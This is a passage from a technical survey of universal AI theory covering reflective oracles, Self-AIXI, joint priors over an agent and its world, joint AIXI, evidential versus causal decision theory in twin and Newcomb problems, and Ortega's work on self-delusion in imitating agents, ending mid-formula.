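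Like ζ and ξ, ρ merges with the truth in any world that one of its programs describes. Because ρ drops the probability of programs that never finish, it is closer to Solomonoff induction than a mixture built with a reflective oracle is. According to the paper, the added predictions do little harm if the true environment is computable, because the usual convergence results and bounds on prediction loss still hold.

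The inductor also has two disadvantages. Each inductor is tied to one prior, so all agents that use it must share that prior, whereas a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. The limit on questions also rules out exact planning over an unlimited future, and even an exact Q-value may require infinitely many questions. The agents therefore look a limited number of steps ahead and accept a small error, although they can plan further and more precisely as time passes. The paper builds them around ρ, a single prior over the agent and its world together.

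The paper compares ρ to a neural network trained on records of agents that predict one another. Such a network returns a prediction directly, which avoids an endless regress of agents simulating agents. The inductor's predictions, by definition, remain correct once agents act on them, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee this for a network. The paper describes reliably training networks to approximate Bayesian prediction from a simplicity prior as an open problem.

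### Unlimited computation and a shared oracle

One objection to all these agents is that nobody could build them. Wyeth and colleagues answer that they use computability theory as a conceptual tool, and that a program can approximate their solution arbitrarily closely. The approximation is guaranteed only in the limit. When programs have two possible outputs, stage k of the search for an oracle has (2^k + 1)^k possible sets of answers, or about 39 million at stage 5 and 10^30 at stage 10. The search need not check them all, but it may revise an answer after any amount of work, and the theorem gives no estimate of how long an accurate answer takes. The construction shows that an agent's beliefs about itself can be consistent, but it doesn't provide a practical way to compute them.

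The general guarantee also requires the agents to share an oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and they can disagree wherever more than one set of answers is consistent. Suppose two drivers approach each other, each wants to keep to the same side of the road as the other, and each uses an oracle to predict the other. Both keeping left is consistent, and so is both keeping right. If the drivers share an oracle, its answers fit one arrangement for both of them. If they use different oracles, one driver may expect left and the other right, and they collide. They might learn from experience in a case this simple, but the general guarantee no longer holds, because a policy that is computable with one oracle may lie outside the class that another oracle defines.

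Wyeth and colleagues concede that assuming all players use the same oracle is hard to justify. They speculate that the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for subagents within one mind. They also argue that people should model others as having roughly their own computing power, and that bounded minds must eventually stop reasoning about each other's reasoning. A reflective oracle is one possible model of where that reasoning stops, but it doesn't explain why separate minds would stop at the same answer.

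The objection is much weaker for a single agent that predicts itself. It can sensibly use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment. The true environment doesn't have to consult the oracle, because the class contains every computable environment.

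## One prior over the agent and its world together

With a reflective oracle, Self-AIXI can include its own policy among its candidate policies and agents like itself among its candidate environments. But it still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it can't learn about one from the other. Even if it meets an exact copy of itself, it can't use its self-model to predict the copy. A single prior over the agent and its world together removes this restriction.

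### Two priors multiplied together

Self-AIXI gives a policy π the weight ω(π) and an environment ν the weight w(ν). Its prior weight for the pair is the product ω(π)w(ν), as if someone had drawn the two independently. Bayes' rule multiplies this by the probability that the pair gives to the history so far. After actions a and percepts e, the weight of the pair is therefore proportional to

[ω(π) π(a||e)] × [w(ν) ν(e||a)]

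This is why Self-AIXI can update the two sets of weights separately, and why it never connects them, however long the history. Wyeth and Hutter call the sum over all pairs the dualistic mixture, and they attribute its independence assumption to Self-AIXI. The version Wyeth and colleagues built with a reflective oracle has the same structure, because its ζ and ξ come from separate classes.

The island example shows the drawback of this. Suppose the agent considers two policies, equally likely, that differ only in whether the agent swims or sinks once it is in the water. Jumping is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 for staying. Now the agent sees a copy of itself jump in and swim to the better island. Self-AIXI's policy weights do not respond to percepts, so it still values jumping at 0.45 and stays. Another agent might believe that the swimmer has an 80% chance of sharing its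 policy and is otherwise unrelated to it. That agent would raise its own probability of swimming to 0.9, value jumping at 0.81, and jump.

### Universes and their updates

The alternative starts from universes. A universe λ is a single distribution over whole histories, which fixes both how the agent acts, λ(a|h), and how the world responds, λ(e|ha). The world's part can include other agents, and those agents can have beliefs about this one. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the agent gives each universe a prior weight w(λ) and predicts with the weighted average ρ. It updates the weights twice per step, first on its action and then on the percept:

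w(λ|ha) = w(λ|h) × λ(a|h) / ρ(a|h)

w(λ|hae) = w(λ|ha) × λ(e|ha) / ρ(e|ha)

Here ρ(a|h) is the agent's self-model, which averages λ(a|h) with weights w(λ|h). ρ(e|ha) is its model of the world, which averages λ(e|ha) with weights w(λ|ha). The two ratios have the same form as Self-AIXI's, but both now update the same weights, so the agent has already updated on its own action when it predicts a percept.

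The paper illustrates this with two equally likely universes, each with two actions and two percepts. In the first universe, the agent takes action 0 with probability 0.9, and percept 0 follows with probability 0.9 whatever the agent did. In the second, both probabilities are 0.1. (The paper uses ε in place of 0.1.) If the agent takes action 0, the weight of the first universe rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of percept 0 is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that considered the same two environments but updated only on percepts would assign percept 0 a probability of 0.5. The action doesn't affect the percept in either universe, and is informative only because the agent doesn't know which universe it is in.

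An agent can plan with ρ in the same ways as before. A full planner, like AIXI, uses only ρ(e|ha). A one-step planner, like Self-AIXI, also needs a self-model, for which it uses ρ(a|h) in place of ζ.

With a joint prior, the grain of truth is one condition instead of two. The mixture ρ must dominate the true universe, in which the agent's actual policy interacts with the actual environment. If it does, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem guarantees that the agent's forecasts of both actions and percepts merge with the truth. As with Self-AIXI's policy class, changing the prior can change the agent's policy, and therefore the universe that the prior must cover.

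### When a joint prior changes nothing

To compare the two kinds of prior, we need to split a universe into a policy and an environment. Some universes can be split in more than one way. For example, a policy might always pull the left lever, which pays 0.6 in both the generous and the stingy world. Pairing this policy with either world gives the same distribution over histories, so the universe doesn't determine what the right lever would pay. The split is unique if the universe is "fully supported", meaning that it gives every finite history a positive probability.

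Proposition 3.17 of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* covers fully supported universes. Suppose the prior is a product, so that w(λ) = w(π)w(ν) for every universe λ made up of a policy π and an environment ν. Then

ρ(a|h) = ζ(a|h) and ρ(e|ha) = ξ(e|ha)

where ζ and ξ are mixtures with the weights w(π) and w(ν), each updated separately. The full planner therefore acts exactly as a dualistic agent that plans optimally in ξ, and the one-step planner is Self-AIXI. Putting the agent inside its hypotheses makes no difference by itself. Any difference has to come from a coupled prior, which is one that isn't a product.

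A dualistic agent can match the behavior of an agent with a coupled prior if both plan fully. One can always derive the environment ρ(e|ha) from the mixture and give it to the dualistic agent as its only hypothesis. The two agents will then act identically, and the paper concedes that the difference between them is "mainly philosophical" in this case. The difference matters for agents that explore to reduce their uncertainty, for example by Thompson sampling. The dualistic agent is certain of its one environment and so has nothing to explore, while the other agent still doesn't know which universe it is in.

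### Measuring how coupled a prior is

The paper measures coupling by comparing a universe's weight with the weight that it would have if policy and environment were independent:

S(λ) = log₂ [ w(λ) / (w(π) w(ν)) ]

It calls S the degree of functional similarity. The average of S under the prior is the mutual information between policy and environment, the number of bits that learning one would reveal about the other. This average is zero exactly when the prior is a product.

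The main reason to expect coupling, and the source of the name, is that the world may contain agents similar to this one. Two agents may be similar because they have a common origin, like copies of one AI model or relatives who share genes, or because they separately arrived at the same solution to a similar problem. In both cases, how one agent acts is evidence about how the other will act, even if neither affects the other.

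One round of a game with a twin gives a small example. The agent and the twin each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move, and the agent then receives the twin's move as its percept. There are four universes:

| Agent | Twin | Prior weight | Weight if independent | S (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| defects | defects | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
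| cooperates | defects | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.32 |
| defects | cooperates | 0.05 | 0.25 | −2.32 |

The average of S is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32, or about 0.53 bits. If the agent were certain that the twin always made the same move, it would be 1 bit. (For the universes to be fully supported, each must also give the other moves a tiny probability. This does not affect the mutual information, which depends only on the prior weights.)

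These weights belong to an agent that is 80% confident that the other player is an exact copy, and otherwise treats it as independent, so each matching pair of moves gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45. After cooperating, the agent assigns probability 0.9 to the other player having cooperated. After defecting, it assigns 0.1. If it then sees that the moves match, its confidence that it faces a copy rises from 0.8 to 0.89. If they differ, its confidence drops to almost zero. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds a prior for a repeated game in the same way. The next section discusses whether expecting the other player's move to match gives the agent a reason to cooperate.

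Mutual information measures any dependence, including dissimilarity. If the mixed cases had weights of 0.45 and the matching ones 0.05, the agent would expect the other player to do the opposite of whatever it did, and the mutual information would still be 0.53 bits. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and keeps the name because it focuses on similarity.

### What coupling gains in prediction

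Suppose that λ is the true universe. Since ρ is at least w(λ)λ, the kind of bound that held for ζ's loss in predicting the agent now covers actions and percepts together. Compared with predicting from λ itself, ρ's total expected extra loss can never exceed

−log w(λ)

This bounds the loss over the agent's life, however long, so the errors must eventually approach zero. With a product prior, the bound is −log w(π) − log w(ν). The two bounds differ by S(λ), so a coupled prior has a better guarantee in universes where S is positive and a worse one where S is negative.

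In the twin game, the coupled prior's bound is 1.15 bits if the players make the same move and 4.32 bits if they don't. The product prior's bound is 2 bits either way. These bounds are almost exact here because each universe makes one outcome almost certain. Averaged over the coupled prior, the loss is 1.47 bits, 0.53 bits less than under the product prior. All of the gain comes from predicting the twin. The agent's own move adds 1 bit to the loss under either prior. The twin's move adds another bit under the product prior, but under the coupled prior it adds 0.15 bits if it matches the agent's and 3.32 bits if it doesn't.

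The gain could be most useful when the agent has never seen the other player act. A dualistic agent has to extrapolate from the other player's past behavior, whereas an agent with a coupled prior can also consider what it would do itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, on average, coupling never makes predictions worse. If ρ_d is the mixture that uses the product of the same weights w(π) and w(ν), the average gain is

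Σ ρ(h) log [ ρ(h) / ρ_d(h) ]

summed over histories of a given length, which is never negative. But this is an average under the agent's own coupled prior. Anyone who believes ρ will expect ρ to predict better than any alternative, whether or not the belief is sensible. The result is no evidence that the real world contains agents similar to this one, and if it doesn't, the coupled prior can do worse.

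Strong coupling can also gain the agent nothing, as the paper notes. Suppose the agent has one of three policies, which cooperate with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 and have prior weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The other player cooperates with probability 0.2 if the agent has the middle policy, and with probability 0.8 otherwise. The policy fully determines the environment, so the mutual information is 1 bit, almost twice as much as in the twin game. Yet each of the four outcomes of a single round has probability 1/4, as under the product prior, so the agent learns nothing about the other player's move from its own.

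Coupling also doesn't add to the universes the agent can eventually learn to predict, as long as the product prior uses the same w(π) and w(ν). Both are sums that include w(λ), so their product is at least w(λ)². The product prior's bound is therefore at most twice the coupled prior's, and it is finite whenever the coupled prior's is. But the coupled prior's bound can be infinite when the product prior's is finite. For example, an agent certain that the twin was an exact copy would give the mixed cases no weight, so a single mismatch would rule out all its hypotheses.

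These comparisons hold the true universe fixed, but two agents with different priors may act differently and so produce different universes. The paper points out that a fairer test would fix the environment, let each agent act in it, and compare their losses.

A dualistic agent can make the same forecasts in another way. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.8 to an environment in which the other player copies its move, and 0.2 to one in which the other player tosses a coin. If it cooperates, it too expects cooperation with probability 0.9. The paper finds that in the repeated game, the two agents' forecasts agree exactly as long as the players' past moves have matched. The dualistic agent is wrong about the causation, since the twin moves at the same time and can't copy its move, but this doesn't hurt its predictions.

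### Why a simplicity prior is always coupled

The twin game's prior was a choice, whereas a universal agent weights each universe by the length of the programs that produce it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such a prior is coupled for any universal machine, as long as there are at least two actions and two percepts. The coupling also has no upper limit, because for any number there is a policy and an environment whose S exceeds it.

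The intuition is that a program for a whole universe can use the same code twice. If K stands for the length of the shortest program, then roughly, and up to a constant,

S(λ) ≈ K(π) + K(ν) − K(λ)

Suppose the agent and another player both run the same 1,000-bit routine and little else. Describing the policy and the environment separately takes about 2,000 bits, but a program for the universe needs the routine only once and takes about 1,000. The simplicity prior therefore gives this universe about 2^1000 times the weight it would have if the agent and its world were independent.

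The proof makes this precise for a family of universes in which a single function F of the history decides both which of two actions is more likely and which of two percepts is more likely. Take any program that produces this policy together with some environment, which may be the wrong one. To sample what the policy does after a given history, run the program repeatedly until it happens to generate that history, and then read off the next action. Translating this action into the matching percept gives a sample of what the right environment does. A fixed number of extra bits thus turns any program that contains the policy into a program for the whole universe. It follows that w(λ) ≥ c·w(π) for some constant c > 0 that is the same for the entire family, and a similar argument gives w(λ) ≥ c·w(ν). Substituting both into the definition of S gives

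S(λ) ≥ log c² − log w(λ)

There are infinitely many such functions F, and the weights of their universes sum to at most 1. Some of these weights are therefore arbitrarily small, so S can be arbitrarily large.

The paper calls this family contrived, but it extends the theorem to other policies and environments that share subroutines, if one can infer the subroutines from their behavior. The theorem doesn't show how strongly a typical agent is coupled to a typical world, or that the product prior is unreasonable. Wyeth and Hutter's dualistic mixture, with weights 2^−K(π) and 2^−K(ν), also favors simplicity, but it measures the complexity of the agent and the world separately. The choice between the two priors depends on whether code shared by the agent and its world should count once or twice.

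### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to build an agent on such a prior is to treat actions and percepts as one long sequence and predict it by Solomonoff induction. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. Let U be the universal distribution, a mixture of all lower semicomputable distributions over such sequences. Joint AIXI plans optimally, as AIXI does, but uses U(e|ha) as its model of the environment. The weights on the distributions in the mixture therefore depend on the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, often without proof, that this approach fails, and Wyeth and Hutter set out to check.

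Joint AIXI is not guaranteed to learn as much as AIXI, even though U dominates the dualistic mixture. U dominates because a program for a policy and a program for an environment can be run in alternation to form a universe. But this dominance applies to the probability of the whole history, including the actions, while planning uses only the probabilities of the percepts given the actions. A distribution can predict whole histories well and still predict percepts given actions poorly.

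Wyeth and Hutter show this with a simple environment that has two actions, 0 and 1, and whose percept is a reward equal to the action. AIXI's class contains this environment with some weight w > 0. Whatever actions the agent takes, AIXI's mixture gives the resulting rewards a total probability of at least w, so AIXI must learn that the reward copies the action.

Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Wyeth and Hutter adapt a 2011 theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that, on some sequence of actions, U's probability for the correct copied reward falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often. The product of these probabilities therefore goes to zero, while AIXI's stays above w. So the environment that joint AIXI derives from U does not dominate AIXI's environment mixture, although U dominates the dualistic mixture.

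### How actions can crowd out a good hypothesis

A mixture of two hypotheses shows how this kind of failure can happen. Under the first hypothesis, the agent chooses its actions by tossing a coin, and the reward always copies the action. The second gives each action the agent actually takes a probability of 0.9, but then gives a probability of 0.4 that the whole interaction stops before the reward arrives. If it doesn't stop, the reward copies the action. For each step the agent survives, the first hypothesis gives the action and reward together a probability of 0.5, and the second gives them 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The odds therefore shift towards the second hypothesis by 8% per step. After 50 steps, they are about 47:1, and the mixture gives the copied reward a probability of only slightly more than 0.6.

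The second hypothesis predicts rewards less well than the first, but it gets more weight because it predicts actions better. AIXI's mixture scores hypotheses only on rewards, so the comparison is between 1 and 0.6, and the first hypothesis soon dominates the mixture.

The universal distribution contains many more hypotheses than these two. If some program can generate the agent's actions, another program can generate the same actions and always copy them, and that program would overtake both hypotheses. So no program can generate the sequence that defeats U. Choosing actions at random would not defeat U either, because if the agent followed any computable policy, including tossing a coin, that policy and the copying environment would form a universe in U's class, and U would learn to predict the rewards with probability 1.

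### Normalising the distribution

Like AIXI's environments, U can leave some probability for the sequence ending. Solomonoff's normalisation removes it by dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of these probabilities:

Û(x|h) = U(x|h) / Σ U(x′|h)

where the sum runs over all possible next symbols x′. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this restores learning in every deterministic environment in AIXI's class. As long as the environment keeps producing percepts, the normalised probability of the correct next percept converges to 1, whatever sequence of actions the agent takes. They again adapt a result from the 2011 paper, according to which Û learns any computable pattern at recognisable positions in a sequence, even if an adversary chooses everything in between.

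In the example with two hypotheses, normalising raises the probability of the copied reward from about 0.6 to 1, because neither hypothesis ever predicts a wrong reward. Since Û also learns to predict the copied reward on the sequence that defeats U, the probability that U gives to the wrong reward there must go to zero. U fails to learn that there will be a reward at all. In the long run, joint AIXI would not expect wrong rewards in the copying environment, but it would keep expecting its world to end.

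The proof for Û does not cover environments that respond at random. It is an open problem whether normalising restores learning in these environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. AIXI does not need to exclude them, because its mixture dominates every environment in its class for every sequence of actions.

### Would joint AIXI ever choose the bad sequence?

The theorem shows that a bad sequence of actions exists, but nobody has shown that joint AIXI would produce one. Joint AIXI's policy is harder to compute than anything in U's class, so the true universe lies outside the class and the theorems about merging don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume that an adversary picks the actions. They stress that joint AIXI may never take the bad actions and might still learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

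In the copying environment, at least, joint AIXI could fail in this way only by acting badly. The best policy there is to take action 1 forever. A program can generate any sequence with only finitely many 0s, and U learns to predict the rewards on all such sequences. A bad sequence must therefore contain infinitely many 0s, and the agent misses a reward at each one. Joint AIXI could still fail, since an agent that is wrong about its environment may well keep acting badly, but if it settled on the best action, it would also learn that the reward copies its action.

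Updating on actions might also help joint AIXI in some environments. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that AIXI's mixture doesn't dominate joint AIXI's environment either, in which case each would sometimes predict much better than the other. They also describe a third mixture that dominates both. It mixes the environment parts of all the universes in U's class and updates their weights on percepts alone, like the agent that gave percept 0 a probability of 0.5 in the two-universe example. It dominates joint AIXI's environment because U belongs to its own class, so U's environment part is one of the hypotheses in the mixture.

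A reflective oracle removes the reason for assuming an adversary. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that the oracle places joint planners inside their own model class, as it does reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI, provided that their environment also runs on programs with access to the same oracle. Their predictions of actions and percepts then merge with the true probabilities. The paper proves the same for agents that use the Reflective Universal Inductor and plan approximately.

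## Whether an agent's own action counts as evidence about the world

A joint prior assigns a probability to every history, including the agent's own actions. To choose an action, the agent needs to know what would follow from each option. It can derive this from the prior in two ways, which lead to opposite moves in the twin game.

### Conditioning and intervening

An agent that conditions treats its action as a piece of news. It updates its weights on the action, then predicts the percept:

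ρ(e|ha) = Σ w(λ|ha) λ(e|ha)

An agent that intervenes treats its action as if someone had set it by hand. It works out what the action would lead to in each universe, but leaves the weights of the universes alone:

ρ(e|h, do(a)) = Σ w(λ|h) λ(e|ha)

Both sums run over universes and differ only in the weights. The "do" notation comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. In the earlier example with two universes, conditioning on action 0 gives percept 0 a probability of 0.82, while intervening gives it 0.5.

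Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, connect this choice to an old dispute in philosophy. In their model, a hidden state s may influence both what the agent does and what it then receives. Evidential decision theory takes the action with the highest expected payoff under P(e|a), and causal decision theory does the same under P(e|do(a)):

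P(e|a) = Σ P(s|a) P(e|s,a)

P(e|do(a)) = Σ P(s) P(e|s,a)

For an agent with a joint prior, the hidden state is the universe. Defenders of the causal theory argue that an action under an agent's control shouldn't change its beliefs about things the action can't affect. Defenders of the evidential theory reply that if an action is more likely in some states than in others, taking it provides information about the state, regardless of whether the action affects the state.

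In this version, the twin game has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. (Dividing by 3 would bring the payoffs into the usual range without changing any choice.) The prior gives a weight of 0.45 to each universe where the moves match and 0.05 to each where they differ.

If the agent conditions on its own action, it expects the twin to cooperate with probability 0.9 when the agent cooperates and 0.1 when the agent defects. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2, so it cooperates. If the agent intervenes, it expects the twin to cooperate with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 1.0 and defecting 2.0, so it defects.

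An intervening agent defects here whatever it believes about the twin, because defecting adds exactly 1 to its payoff against either move. A conditioning agent's choice depends on how similar it thinks the players are. If it believes the twin is an exact copy with probability α and otherwise tosses a coin, cooperating has an expected payoff of 1 + α and defecting 2 − α, so the agent cooperates if α is above one half.

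With a product prior, the two methods predict the same percepts, so AIXI and Self-AIXI don't face this choice.

Intervening also requires information that the probabilities don't contain. Everitt and colleagues point out that one can merge all the hidden states into one without changing the probability of any history. Merging them wouldn't change how a conditioning agent behaves, but it would make an intervening agent act like a conditioning one. If we merged the four universes of the twin game into the single universe ρ, even an agent following the causal theory would cooperate. Someone has to decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and colleagues knew of no general principle for deciding this.

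### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

The evidential theory has two versions when an agent has many choices ahead of it. The agent can condition on its next action only, or on the whole policy it intends to follow for the rest of its life. In the second version, the agent also treats what it would do in situations it may never reach as evidence.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. Suppose half of all people are infected, 80% of the infected and 20% of the healthy pet the kitten, and infection has a utility of −10 and petting a utility of 1. An agent that conditions on its action expects −7 from petting and −2 from refusing, so it refuses. An agent that treats its action as an intervention expects −4 from petting and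 −5 from refusing, so it pets the kitten.

In a longer version, the agent may first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that conditions on its next action goes to the doctor, because it has no evidence yet from how it responds to a kitten. An agent that conditions on its policy takes the fact that it would refuse any kitten as a sign that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor and saves the fee. Everitt and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent for intervening agents, because future actions that the agent sets by intervention carry no evidence about the present.

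They ran programs for all three rules on these problems and on three versions of Newcomb's problem. In the basic version, a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 into an opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and has left the box empty otherwise. A transparent box holds $1,000, and the agent can take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. The last column of the table gives the behavior that earns the most.

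| Problem | Conditions on next action | Conditions on policy | Intervenes | Earns the most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | one box | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Newcomb with a contract | doesn't sign, one box | doesn't sign, one box | signs, one box | doesn't sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | doesn't look, one box | doesn't look, one box | indifferent to looking, both boxes | indifferent to looking, one box |
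| Kitten | refuses | refuses | pets | pets |
| Kitten and doctor | doctor, refuses | no doctor, refuses | doctor, pets | doctor, pets |

The contract costs $300,000 and binds the agent to pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The intervening agent signs it before the prediction, since signing then causes the predictor to expect one box. It ends up with $700,000, while the conditioning agents get $1,000,000 without signing it. But the conditioning agents refuse a free look into the opaque box, because they would take both boxes once they saw the contents. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favored taking both boxes in the basic version of the problem and 21.3% favored taking one.

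The causal agent in their paper intervenes only on the action it is considering. It treats its past actions as evidence, and when it plans ahead, it treats each planned action as past from the next step on. Suppose the payoff in the twin game arrives one step late, after a blank percept. The delay changes nothing about the twin, but by the time the payoff arrives, the agent's plan already counts its own move as evidence about the twin. The agent therefore values cooperation at 1.8 and defection at 1.2, so it cooperates.

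An agent avoids this if it never updates its weights on any of its actions, past or present. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the causal option this way, and "intervening" has this stricter meaning from here on.

### Best responses and equilibria for agents that condition

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* opts for conditioning. It defines an embedded best response as a policy π that has the highest possible value, after every history, under the distribution

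ρ^π(a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = π(a₁) ρ(e₁|a₁) × … × π(aₜ|h) ρ(eₜ|haₜ)

Here π takes the place of the agent's self-model, but the agent still predicts each percept with weights that it has updated on its actions. Joint AIXI plans in the same way. (The definition needs ρ to give every history a positive probability, which causes trouble when an agent becomes certain of its choice.)

The paper gives two reasons for conditioning: it allows forms of cooperation that causal reasoning rules out, and it fits today's large predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow interventions. The first reason will persuade only readers who already think that cooperating with a copy is rational. The second is a reason to expect that real agents will condition, but it doesn't show that they should.

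To describe how such agents behave together, the paper revises the idea of a Nash equilibrium, in which a player who considers deviating assumes that the others' policies would stay the same. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs ρ, and ρ gives the correct probabilities for what actually happens. In the approximate version, ρ only has to be within total variation distance ε of the correct probabilities. Mutual cooperation between twins is a subjective embedded equilibrium because each expects the other's move to match its own, so each cooperates and then sees the other cooperate.

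The main convergence theorem concerns players who repeat a known game forever and see all past moves. If each player follows an embedded best response and has a ρ that dominates the true universe, then for every ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability above 1−ε, the players' policies and beliefs form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the remaining game. Their policies are best responses by construction, and their beliefs become accurate through the merging of opinions.

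In the paper's example, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise assumes the other's policy was drawn independently from the same prior over deterministic policies. As in the single game, an agent cooperates when its current probability of facing a copy is above one half.

Suppose the prior probability α that the other player is a copy is 0.3, half of the prior weight is on policies that defect in the first round, and a quarter is on policies that defect again after mutual defection. Both agents start by defecting. A copy was certain to make the same move, while an independent player had an even chance of doing so, so the probability of a copy rises to 0.46. After another round of defection it is 0.63, and the agents cooperate from the third round on. Intervening agents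 that care only about the current round would defect in every round.

Cooperation isn't guaranteed, however. Let m be the prior weight on policies that always defect against a defector. If α is at most m/(1+m), matching defections never become strong enough evidence of a copy, and the agents defect forever. With m = 0.5, α has to be above one third to avoid this. Permanent defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't favor cooperation. According to the paper, a simplicity prior should lead to cooperation because it gives extra weight to universes with identical agents.

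In a subjective equilibrium, each player can have its own view of what would happen if it deviated. An *embedded equilibrium* replaces these views with a single distribution q over possible universes, which all players know and use only to predict what follows actions they never take. If all players start with the same ρ, their behavior comes to resemble that of an ε-embedded equilibrium. If q keeps the other players' policies fixed when one player deviates, the result is an ordinary Nash equilibrium and the twins defect, but if q makes the twins' moves match, cooperation is an equilibrium. The theory takes q as given. For example, q could come from facts about kinship or from a designer who makes an agent play against itself.

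The subjective version becomes much weaker when players also have to learn the rewards. The paper proves that any deterministic policies can then form a subjective embedded equilibrium if the players have suitable beliefs about the actions nobody takes. A player might believe, for instance, that any deviation leads to disaster. So in this setting, convergence to such an equilibrium doesn't show that the agents behave well. Any deterministic policies can also form a subjective Nash equilibrium in this way, so conditioning isn't the cause.

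### Mistaking a choice for evidence

Pedro Ortega has argued the opposite since about 2010. In his view, an agent may predict its own actions and even choose by sampling from those predictions, but it must never treat its choice of action as evidence about the world.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how treating one's own action as evidence can go wrong. In an adapted version of its example, a prize is behind one of two doors, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model trained on records of the expert, without access to what the expert knew, learns that the expert opens each door half of the time and that the prize is always behind the door the expert opens. Both are correct as predictions about the expert.

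Now the model acts in the expert's place. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it samples a door from its predictions, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose it picks the left door. In the model's joint distribution, the left door goes with a prize on the left, so

P(prize on the left | left) = 1

The model is now certain of winning, and it would have been just as certain if it had picked the right door. Its real chance is one half, which is what intervening gives:

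P(prize on the left | do(left)) = P(prize on the left) = 1/2

Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion. Opening the door corrects it here, but it can persist in longer tasks. They also describe a slot machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An agent imitates the expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm is best. When the agent conditioned on its past actions, it mostly pulled a wrong arm in two of three runs, but when it treated them as interventions, it was pulling the best arm nearly every time by the end of all three runs.

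Three runs are weak evidence, but the arithmetic explains the pattern. For a conditioning agent, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that this arm, rather than any given other arm, is the best by 0.6/0.1 = 6. Getting no reward multiplies them by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. An unrewarded pull therefore still doubles the odds in favor of the arm, so repeated failures only make the agent more confident in it. For an intervening agent, only the factor of 1/3 applies.

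Conditioning does no harm if the agent sees whatever the expert saw, and little harm if the percepts soon reveal it. Intervening is reliable only if the assumed causal model is correct. If a host places the prize behind whichever door someone opens, the choice determines where the prize is, and intervening, like conditioning, gives a probability of 1 that the prize is behind the opened door. Every combination of door and prize has the same probability under this model as under the one where the expert sees the prize and then picks its door, so records of the expert alone can't show which model is correct.

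Ortega and colleagues also describe how to train a sequence model to treat its own actions as interventions. During training, the model samples an action, and the history continues from there. Its score, however, depends on the probability it gave to the action the expert would have taken at that point. The model thus learns to predict good actions without treating its own as evidence about the world. This weakens the argument that using large predictive models forces us to condition on their actions, but the method needs an expert who can respond to the situations the model's actions create. Ortega and colleagues considered the problem open when only recorded demonstrations are available.

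### An imitator that never learns from its choices

Ortega and Daniel Braun turned this principle into a general method, the Bayesian control rule, in 2010. The agent keeps a weighted mixture of hypotheses, each of which generates both actions and percepts, and updates the weights using only percepts. To act, it draws a hypothesis according to the current weights and takes an action that hypothesis generates, which is a form of Thompson sampling.

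*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) combines this rule with a universal mixture over programs that generate whole histories. The paper argues for the rule by comparing two programs that predict the same percepts after every action but predict different actions. Percepts can't distinguish the two programs. An agent that conditioned on its own actions would still shift weight towards the program that better predicted them, even though it had learned nothing about the world.

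Joint AIXI has a worse form of this problem, because a program that predicts actions well can outweigh one that predicts percepts better. Intervening prevents this, because the agent then predicts percepts with a mixture that dominates the environment part of every universe in its class, whatever actions the agent takes.

Ortega's agent still updates its beliefs about its own actions when it observes the world, but it does not treat those actions as evidence about the world. Suppose that each of the four universes in the twin game repeats its moves in every round. In the first round, the agent samples its move and ignores the payoffs, so it cooperates with probability 0.5. This move does not change its beliefs about the twin. If it then sees the twin cooperate, it rules out the universes in which the twin defects. The remaining two have weights of 0.45 and 0.05, so the agent cooperates with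 probability 0.9 in the next round.

The agent doesn't maximise reward. It tries to do what the world would have done in its place. For example, its history might contain a series of questions with answers, followed by a question that it has to answer. Its own past answers teach it nothing, so it depends on seeing answers that others give. In Ortega's setup, a random draw decides each time whether the world or the agent supplies the answer. The total expected divergence between the agent's answers and those the world would have given is then at most

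r ln(1/w(μ))

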